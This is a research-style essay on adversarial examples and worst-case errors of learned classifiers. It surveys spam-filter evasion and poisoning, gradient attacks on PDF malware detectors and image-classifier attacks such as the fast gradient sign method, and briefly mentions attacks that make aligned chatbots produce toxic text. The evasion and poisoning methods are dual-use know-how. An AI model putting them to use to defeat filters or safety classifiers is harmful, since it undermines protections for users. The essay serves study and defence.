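# Why worst-case failures on constructed inputs matter for learned classifiers

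## Average error, worst-case error and the three reasons to care

A learned classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories using rules it learned from labelled examples. Most spam filters and face-recognition systems work this way, as do many of the programs that screen requests to chatbots. These classifiers are usually right in ordinary use, but people who look for inputs that fool them tend to find some. An input that somebody designed or selected to make a classifier err is called an adversarial example. How much these failures matter depends on who supplies the inputs and what we want to know about the classifier.

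### What a test set measures

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an email, and returns a label f(x), such as "spam". Its developers start with a collection of inputs whose correct labels y they know, and set some aside as a test set. Training adjusts the numbers inside f to lower the average loss on the rest, where the loss measures how bad each prediction is. A low training loss is little evidence that f will label new inputs correctly, because f could achieve it by memorising the answers, so developers count its errors on the test set.

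That count is an estimate of the test error, the share of natural inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. "Natural" here means that the inputs arose without anyone trying to make the classifier err. In symbols, test error is

E[1(f(x) ≠ y)]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over the whole population of inputs. As the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* works out, about 10,000 test examples are enough for 95% confidence that the estimate lies within one percentage point of the true figure. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

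This reasoning assumes that the test inputs and the future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution ("i.i.d."). Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* stresses that without this assumption, or some substitute for it, we can conclude nothing about new data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a real case in which the assumption fails without an attacker. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and a test set drawn from the same groups would have shown the same high accuracy. The blood test would still have been useless on real patients. Researchers call such a difference between training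 inputs and later inputs distribution shift.

Sometimes using the classifier causes the shift. The same chapter imagines a lender who notices that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more often than borrowers in sneakers and starts lending on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, but they are no more creditworthy than before. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes two ways the i.i.d. assumption fails once people gain by changing their inputs. The inputs are no longer identically distributed, because attackers can send unusual ones, and they are no longer independent, because an attacker who finds one misclassified input can send it repeatedly.

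### Two meanings of "worst case"

Suppose an attacker starts from a natural input x and may add a change δ from some permitted set Δ(x). In image research Δ(x) often contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The error under the worst permitted change is then

E[max over δ in Δ(x) of 1(f(x+δ) ≠ y)]

Worst-case error is the fraction of natural inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong label. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this fraction. Worst-case error can never be lower than test error, because leaving the input unchanged is permitted, and it can be much higher. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version that averages the worst-case loss on each input instead of counting wrong labels.

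It is still an average, though. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that the measure is "not truly worst case", because it treats the starting point as random when a real attacker may be free to choose it. The true worst case is

max over x in A of 1(f(x) ≠ y)

where A is the set of all inputs the attacker could submit and y is the correct label of x. This quantity has only two possible values. It is 1 if A contains a single mistake, and otherwise 0.

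In a hypothetical example, a classifier mislabels 200 of 10,000 natural photographs, so its test error is 2%. For 6,000 of the photographs, including those 200, some small permitted change to the pixels produces a wrong label, so its error under the worst permitted change is 60%. Its true worst-case error, the largest error on any single input, is 1, and it would still be 1 if only one photograph could be mislabelled.

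Such a strict standard is hard to use, but *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would apply it. Defenders submit a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers, who can read all of its code, submit any image they like. If every human judge sees an unambiguous bird and the program answers "bicycle", that one image defeats the defence. The program is not penalised for abstaining on an attacker's image, but it must label at least 80% of a set of ordinary photographs correctly, so it cannot abstain on everything.

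Most research has used the average over small changes instead of the contest because the contest needs human judges. Someone has to decide the right label for an arbitrary image, which is slow and expensive. If a change is too small to alter the true class, the altered image can keep the original's label. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow called the resulting set-up a toy game, good for basic research but not a model of real security problems. Carlini and colleagues accept that it is highly limited. They argue that a classifier that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, though one that withstands small changes may still fail under those attacks.

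Worst-case error is also harder to measure than average error, which can be estimated by sampling. Searching every permitted change for the worst case is usually infeasible, so researchers run the strongest attacks they know and count the examples the classifier still gets right. Robust accuracy estimated this way is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no permitted change to an example will cause an error, but as Carlini and colleagues note, such proofs generally cover a specific set of examples and don't guarantee anything about others.

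### Threat models

The contents of Δ(x), or of A, depend on the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues hold that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

Attackers differ in their goals and abilities. A malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the opposite error. An intruder at a guarded door needs the camera to mistake him for a particular person who has access, since going unrecognised won't get him in. An attacker on an image classifier may be able to set every pixel, while the malware author can rewrite code freely as long as the program still does its damage.

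Attacks are usually classed as white-box, where the attacker knows the classifier's internals, or black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical, and says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering, is that a defence should hold even if its workings become public. Following it, Carlini and colleagues want every defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. The order of moves also matters. If the attacker goes first, the defender can train on the attacks and, in Goodfellow's account, usually wins. The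 problem is much harder for defenders who must commit first, as anyone who deploys a fixed classifier does.

### One mistake, many times

An illustrative calculation, again with invented figures, shows how a very low test error can coexist with total failure. A spam filter misses 0.1% of bad messages. A sender writes 3,000 variants of one message, each with an independent 0.1% chance of getting past. The filter catches all of them with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so at least one gets through with probability

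1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

The sender tries variants of the message on a few accounts opened with the same email provider, then sends everybody the one that arrives. The filter now stops none of that campaign, even though its test error on natural mail has not changed.

A better filter only delays this. If a filter misses 0.01% of bad messages, a sender who writes 3,000 variants has about a 26% chance of getting at least one through, and a sender who writes 30,000 has a 95% chance. This arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent. Three thousand light rewordings may all contain the phrase that the filter catches, in which case they give the sender little more chance than a single try. But a sender who learns from each rejection can do better than this calculation predicts. If the tries have different chances of success p_1, p_2 and so on, the probability of at least one success is 1 − ∏(1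 − p_i). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this formula to language models.

Goodfellow applies the same attack to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier with error rate r makes its first mistake after 1/r tries on average, or 50 tries if r is 2%. An attacker with 10,000 submissions can then repeat that mistake in the other 9,950, which raises the error rate under attack to about 99.5%. To keep that rate to 5%, r would have to be roughly one in 10,000, and Goodfellow thinks that on many tasks not even the best possible classifier could reach that. Adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial examples made against it, does not help because it generally leaves r unchanged or raises it.

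A classifier that changes in use would help. In Goodfellow's simplest version, it remembers every input and refuses to classify any it has seen before. He offers this only as a demonstration, because legitimate mail often goes to many people in identical copies, and an attacker can add a little noise to each repeat. A white-box attacker could also collect thousands of different mistakes offline and use each one once. Limiting queries per user is another partial remedy, since most honest users need few.

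Attackers differ in how freely they can probe a classifier. Goodfellow contrasts an intruder who wears specially patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition camera while a guard watches with a propagandist who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts to see which ones a detector flags. The intruder has to use his own face and risks arrest each time he fails. The averaged measure is informative in his case because it gives roughly the share of people whom the right glasses would get past the camera. If he can buy the same system and practise at home, the risk of arrest deters him much less. The propagandist loses nothing when an image is flagged, and he can use any damaging image. Against him, a detector that is right 99% of the time may be of very little use, and any fake it passes gains credibility.

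### Three reasons, three kinds of evidence

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for studying these failures: to defend against attackers, to assess worst-case reliability where nobody attacks, and to compare classifiers with human abilities. They add that the reason should decide the method, so a test of whether spammers without inside access can fool a particular filter will look very different from a test of a self-driving car's vision.

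Anyone who cites defence against attackers as a reason to care about worst-case failures has to show that some real party has a motive and the means to attack. Benefit fraud is a clear case. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks for state workforce agencies, by people who used masks, deepfakes or pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. Altered road signs, a favourite example in the research literature, are a more doubtful case, since Carlini and colleagues remark that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Evidence that a plausible attacker could find a harmful input, deliver it and profit from it supports the defence argument more strongly than evidence that such an input exists.

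Worst-case failures matter for reliability even when nobody is attacking the system. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. If a capable opponent searches for a failure and finds none, that is much stronger evidence of reliability. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measures the difference between random testing and deliberate search, using simulated robots instead of classifiers. The researchers trained a humanoid robot to stand without falling. When they started it from random positions, they needed about 110,000 episodes, in the median case, to see one fall. They then trained a second program to predict falls from records of earlier, clumsier versions of the same robot,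 and tested only the starting positions it rated most dangerous. Finding a fall this way took about 33 episodes. All of those positions came from the robot's ordinary range, so the search selected bad cases rather than creating them. The method depends on the finished robot failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures.

To judge reliability, we also need to know how often a failure would occur by chance, because a disaster that only a deliberate search would find may not matter if nobody is searching. Uesato and colleagues estimate that frequency by testing mostly dangerous cases, then reweighting the results to match how often each kind of case naturally occurs. Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but it receives billions after release, so rare failures can appear even if the distribution never shifts. Jones and colleagues measure how the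 riskiest queries in a small sample grow riskier as the sample grows, and use this trend to forecast the worst query among 90,000 from a sample of 900. For misuse, 86% of those forecasts came within a factor of ten. Other researchers study only the worst case in language models. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, count any input that makes a chatbot produce toxic text, mostly without asking who would send it.

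By 2019, the gap between human and machine scores had become small on many benchmarks. Carlini and colleagues observe that an adversary could nevertheless often reduce the same machines to random guessing, on inputs that would not trouble even the least informed person. They take this to suggest a fundamental difference in how humans and machines reach decisions. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports a related complaint from critics that test scores give a skewed picture of ability, especially in comparisons of humans with machines. Benchmarks can mislead in the other direction as well. Goodfellow notes that people are not very good at naming some of the obscure classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, such as the dhole, a wild dog.

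This last purpose doesn't require a plausible attacker. The most useful kind of test for it is a change too small for a person to notice, even though a spammer might never bother to make one. The comparison does require people to label the same altered inputs that the machine labels, under stated conditions. Viewing time is one condition that matters, because Carlini and colleagues mention evidence that people in a hurry are also fooled by some adversarial examples.

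## Spam filters and senders who adapt, 2004 to 2013

The case for studying attackers is older than deep learning and came from email, where senders could find out whether a filter had blocked their messages and rewrite the blocked ones. Early statistical spam filters worked well until senders began to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Developers adjusted the filters, and senders found new tricks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this contest as a game and worked out the best moves. Methods for data that drifts over time already existed, but they didn't allow the drift to depend on the classifier, as spam's does.

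### The cheapest disguise and the best reply

In the game, a defender chooses a classifier, and an adversary may alter malicious messages but not legitimate ones. The adversary loses W_i(x_i, x_i′) by changing feature i of a message from x_i to x_i′, and the losses from separate changes add up. The adversary gains a fixed amount, ΔU, when a spam message is delivered. The defender gains from correct labels and loses from mistakes, and loses far more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through.

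The defender begins with naive Bayes, the standard method for spam at the time. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the words as if they were independent:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legit | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | legit)]

The filter blocks x if this sum exceeds a threshold. The adversary looks for the set of changes that brings the sum down to the threshold at the lowest cost, and makes them if that cost is less than ΔU. Finding that set is NP-hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues give a fast method that can approximate it to any desired accuracy.

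Take a filter that looks at only three words, with invented frequencies:

| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Factor if present | Factor if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 50% | 2.5% | 20 | 0.51 |
| agenda | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| thanks | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 1.5 |

Half of all mail is spam, and the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam are above 1. A spam message that contains only "prize" has odds of 20 × 1.1 × 1.5 = 33. Adding "agenda" lowers the odds to 3, and adding "thanks" instead lowers them to 5.5, so neither word is enough alone. Adding both lowers the odds to 0.5, and the filter lets the message through. Deleting "prize" would also work, but that word is the sales pitch. If the adversary's penalty is 5 for deleting it and 1 for each added word, the adversary adds both words for a total penalty of 2.

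A defender who can predict this calculates how often each message would appear as disguised spam. If A(x) is the adversary's altered version of x, then

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x for which A(x) = x′

In the example, the adversary turns every spam message containing "prize" into one with all three words. Half of all spam now has all three, compared with 0.1% of legitimate mail, so the odds that such a message is spam rise from 0.5 to 500 and the filter blocks it. Legitimate messages with "prize" but not all three words now get through, since the defender expects no spam of that form. In experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary's changes also sometimes reduced the number of legitimate messages blocked. But in the example, a spammer can beat the new filter by going back to the original message.

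The tests compared naive Bayes with an adversary-aware filter on two email collections. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam. The adversary could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. When blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam before any attack. It missed all 481 after the adversary added words and 408 after synonym changes. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 after added words and 164 after synonym changes, and blocked at most one legitimate message.

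That recovery depended on the defender knowing the adversary's costs and strategy, and on the adversary not expecting the defender to adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting on Ling-Spam, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Senders added innocent words until the filter learned to associate them with spam. They then dropped those words, which looked innocent again after the next round of training. The adversary-aware filter still did better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

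### Learning about a filter by sending it mail

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that this adversary knows every probability inside the filter. Real senders rarely do, and have to rely on prior knowledge, observation and experiment. The paper therefore asks how much experimenting an attacker needs. Its attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit others to see the verdict. Each message carries a penalty for departing from the attacker's ideal message. The attacker wants an accepted message whose penalty is close to the lowest possible, and does not need to reconstruct the filter to find one. An attack counts as efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages.

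They proved two results for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes is one of these. If features can vary continuously, an attacker can efficiently get as close to the lowest cost as desired by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The attacker can find that feature by varying each one in turn.

The attack is harder when the filter records only whether each word is present or absent. Deciding whether a given word can affect the filter's decision is then NP-complete, but the attacker doesn't need to know this. The attacker starts from the accepted message, lists its differences from the ideal spam, removes every unnecessary difference, and then tries to replace pairs of differences with single ones. When no such step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

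Lowd and Meek tried this attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which fits the weights of all the words together. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack took about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. With a 23,000-word dictionary, it took 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the attacks changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search could not start because changing any single permitted word did not change the filter's classification.

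Ten thousand is a lot of test messages, and Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that even a polynomial number of queries may be too many for a real attacker, and that such an attacker can stop at the first message that is good enough. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek found that adding 30 words chosen through test messages would get half of the blocked spam past either filter. Without test messages, a sender could do the same with 150 words or fewer by picking words that were common in sources such as news articles or newsgroup posts but rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them.

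With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But an attacker who could send queries typically had to change only 10 to 12 words to get past maximum entropy, compared with 23 to 34 for naive Bayes. Maximum entropy gave some innocent words very large weights, so each of those words disguised more spam. Attackers without feedback could not easily find those words, and for them naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat. A mail provider could not have determined which filter was safer from test error alone, because that depended on whether senders could test their messages.

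### Hundreds of ways to spell one word

Senders can also disguise words that filters associate with spam. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley (2006), in *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*, list the 25 most common versions of "Viagra" in a public spam collection, among them "Vi@gra", "Viaagrra" and "V|agra". The collection contained hundreds more. A filter that treats each spelling as a separate word could in principle learn them all, but most are too rare to provide enough training examples.

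Their filter used short overlapping strings of characters instead of words. "Viagra" and "viaagra" share the strings "via", "agr" and "gra", so evidence about one spelling carries over to the other. To cope with substituted letters, the filter also recorded each string with its second character removed, so that "iag" and "i@g" both became "ig". The method came second overall in the 2006 spam-filtering contest at TREC, a series of evaluations of text-search systems. It did especially well on Chinese email, but so did many other filters, which made participants suspect that the collection was flawed.

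Changing what the filter measures can thus remove a whole family of tricks at once, but some substitutes share no letters with the word they replace. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, modelled senders who can swap a word for an equivalent, such as "money" for "cash". Such swaps make evasion much easier than a count of changed words would suggest. They also found that choosing the number of words a filter uses by minimising ordinary test error tends to give too few, which makes the filter easier to evade. Grouping equivalent words into one feature helped.

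### Following the gradient

The theorems about queries covered linear classifiers, so one might have hoped that more flexible ones would be safer. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, showed how to attack any classifier whose score g(x) changes smoothly with its input. A positive score means "malicious". The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and solves

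minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the sample has changed. The gradient of g gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way, and returns to the edge of the permitted region after any step that leaves it. The attack pushes the score as low as possible instead of just below zero, because a defender could undo a narrow escape by moving the threshold.

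Biggio and colleagues tested attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detectors counted keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase the counts. Against a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. Attackers who could not see inside the detector trained their own copy on 100 files that the detector had labelled, and attacks on the copy worked nearly as well on the original. According to the 2018 survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, these results were the first to show that non-linear malware detectors could be vulnerable too.

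Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because the attack stalled. Far from the decision boundary, their score was almost flat, so the gradient gave the attack no direction. When the researchers added a term that pulled each sample towards known harmless files, the attack succeeded far more often. The researchers also altered images of a handwritten 3 until a classifier read them as a 7, though they barely resembled a 7. Image classifiers soon became the main subject of this research.

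### When retraining is enough

By then researchers had a common vocabulary for attacks. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and developed it further in *The security of machine learning* (2010). It classifies an attack by the attacker's influence, the harm done and how specific the target is. A "causative" attacker tampers with the training data, while an "exploratory" one only submits inputs to the finished classifier. An "integrity" attack gets harmful inputs accepted, and an "availability" attack causes so many errors, such as blocked legitimate mail, that the system becomes useless. Either kind may target one particular input or any input that achieves the attacker's goal. Huang and colleagues added privacy attacks, which extract confidential information about the training data.

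Senders who add good words or misspell bad ones are exploratory attackers, and the usual defense was to retrain the filter on recent mail. In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining worked well against added good words, especially when it gave recent messages more weight. Once the added words start to appear in spam, the retrained filter no longer counts them as signs of legitimate mail. The sender may also have to query the filter again after it is retrained, though Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the old filter would still help against the new one.

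How well retraining works depends on speed. Suppose a sender finds an effective disguise and mails 100,000 copies an hour. A filter retrained after a day will have let through 2.4 million copies, and one retrained after an hour will have let through 100,000. If each copy earns very little, the faster filter may make the campaign unprofitable. Retraining is therefore a reasonable defence against bulk mail when recipients report spam quickly, senders keep using a disguise long enough for the filter to learn it, and no single message does much damage. It works less well against malicious PDFs, because one opened file can compromise a computer before the detector's developers have an example to train on.

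Labels also take time and money. On the public English collection in the 2006 contest, delayed feedback roughly tripled an error measure for all four versions of the filter built by Sculley and colleagues. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated retraining "a weak solution" because evasion is quick and labelling is expensive.

Retraining also lets causative attackers influence what a filter learns. Barreno and colleagues imagine a sender who plans to advertise with "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first mails the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order can't distinguish the two, so if it learns that the harmless one is legitimate, it will accept the advertisement. Spam containing words typical of legitimate mail can make a filter less accurate even when everybody labels the spam correctly. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning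 exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words reduced a filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) put entire dictionaries into spam messages, so that a filter trained on them would associate almost every word with spam. With about 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes, a popular filter, blocked or flagged as unsure so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing from using it. The messages were enormous, and one defence rejected all of them by discarding any training message that noticeably reduced accuracy.

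Gradual attacks are harder to screen out. Huang and colleagues describe a detector of unusual network traffic that its operators retrained every week, after removing whatever the previous version had flagged. An attacker who added a little extra traffic and increased it by 5% each week could shift the detector's model of normal traffic within a few weeks, so that a later attack escaped detection much more often. Keeping all the old data makes this manipulation much harder, but it also makes the classifier slower to follow legitimate changes. A spam filter that gives recent mail more weight adapts faster to new disguises but is easier for a patient attacker to mislead.

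## Small changes that fool image classifiers, 2013 to 2015

Spam senders and malware authors look for a classifier's mistakes for profit, but the researchers who found the best-known failures of image classifiers were trying to understand what neural networks learn. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. By 2013 such networks were the most accurate image classifiers available. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small for people to notice could make these networks mislabel almost any image.

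### Searching for the nearest mistake

The search started from a correctly labelled image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead, and varied c until they found a small change that worked. The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network comes closer to predicting the label l.

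They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a random selection of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average distortion was under 1% of the range from black to white. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half still received the right label.

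To test whether adversarial examples exploit only the quirks of a single network, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Both had test errors of about 2%. Examples made against the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the changes were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the examples fooled the second network 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. This tendency to fool other models, which also appeared in the attacks on PDF detectors, is called transfer. It suggests that the failures depend partly on what the networks have in common.

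Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. The limits for the eight layers multiply to about 800,000. That doesn't prove that the network will magnify a small change that much, but a low limit would have ruled out adversarial examples.

### Rare but dense

A network with a test error of 2% has evidently learned something general about digits, so it is puzzling that it misclassifies images very close to nearly every test image. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so test sets almost never contain one, but dense, like the rational numbers. A real number picked at random from an interval has zero probability of being a fraction of two whole numbers, yet there are such fractions as close as you like to every real number.

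Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative and is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. Its accuracy on randomly chosen numbers is perfect, but every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Perfect test accuracy is therefore logically compatible with failures near every input. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained how training would produce such a strange rule.

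A neural network could not follow that rule exactly anyway, because its scores change continuously with its input. If a wrong label clearly has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout some small region around that point. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that these regions can be broad. When they moved an image of a 4 steadily in one direction and recorded the network's score for each digit, the wrong labels were stable over a wide range instead of appearing in tiny pockets. Pockets would also make transfer hard to explain, because there is no obvious reason for networks with different designs and training data to have them in the same places.

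### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. If η is this change and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, then

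w·(x + η) = w·x + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = w·x + εmn

No single input changes by more than ε, however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 150,528, or about 150. If the attacker instead chose the sign of each change at random, most of the effects would cancel. With all weights of size 0.1, the score would typically move by εm√n, or about 0.4. The deliberate change is nearly 400 times as effective, though both alter every input by the same amount. This is why a classifier can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a small, calculated change.

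A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but designers often build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network's loss J as approximately linear near a given image. The gradient of J shows whether raising each pixel would increase or decrease the loss, so the attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it:

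η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the earlier search had to solve an optimisation problem for every image. It doesn't look for the smallest successful change, and simply uses the whole permitted amount.

With ε = 0.007, the method made GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it raised one network's error rate from 0.94% to 89.4%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A network for CIFAR-10 mislabelled 87% of images at ε = 0.1.

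The most direct evidence for the linear explanation came from logistic regression, a much simpler, linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. Because the classifier is linear, the method finds the worst permitted change exactly, and the failures can't be due to some hidden irregularity of deep networks. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

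The linear explanation also accounts for some transfer. If networks trained on similar data learn weights that resemble those of the same linear classifier, a change aligned with one network's weights will roughly align with another's. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

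### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin objected that the original score w·x can grow with n too, which would keep the attacker's change to the score in the same proportion to it. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many pixels. At both sizes, a linear classifier had an error of 2.7%, and fooling it on 99% of digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

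Tanay and Griffin's test shows that adding inputs need not make a classifier more fragile, but it doesn't show that the number of inputs never matters. Enlarging a digit makes each stroke cover more pixels, so the evidence for its class grows along with the attacker's power. The result could be different if a classifier gave weight to many extra inputs that carried little evidence about the class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that input dimension does contribute to adversarial examples.

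Their second objection is a counterexample, a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. They generated images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To change the classification, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey to white, and by then a person would change the label too. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the weights also have to differ from the features people use.

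Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. As an illustration, suppose each example has two features. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. Two classifiers label all of these examples correctly:

A(x) = sign(x₁) and B(x) = sign(x₁ + 100x₂)

An attacker must change the first feature by more than 1 to fool A, but can fool B by changing the second feature by just over 0.01. A and B give the same labels on any test set drawn from the same data, because the second feature never varies. If it varies slightly, the tilt lowers accuracy slightly. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a millionth as much variance in one direction as in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

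Images of real digits vary little in many directions. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the MNIST data so that every direction had equal variance, a linear classifier's test error improved slightly, to 1.5%. But the change needed to fool it shrank to around 10⁻¹⁸, and even random disturbances could change its classifications. A developer who chose between the two versions by test error alone would have picked the far more fragile one.

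They suggested that deep networks fail because overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data) causes a non-linear form of the same tilting. Their evidence was that linear classifiers that overfit had adversarial examples much like those of deep networks, with faint changes that look like noise. But their mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, as *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes.

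### Confident labels for meaningless images

The failures described so far begin with a natural image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images without starting from one. Networks labelled these images with near certainty, though people could not recognise anything in them. The evolutionary algorithm they used repeatedly altered images at random and kept any image that the network assigned to some class with higher confidence than the previous best. One version altered individual pixels and produced images resembling television static. Another altered a formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, and tended to produce regular patterns.

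For every digit, an MNIST network with a test error of 0.94% assigned 99.99% confidence to meaningless images within 50 generations. ImageNet classifiers were harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence was about 22%, though 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that it classified with over 99% confidence. With regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

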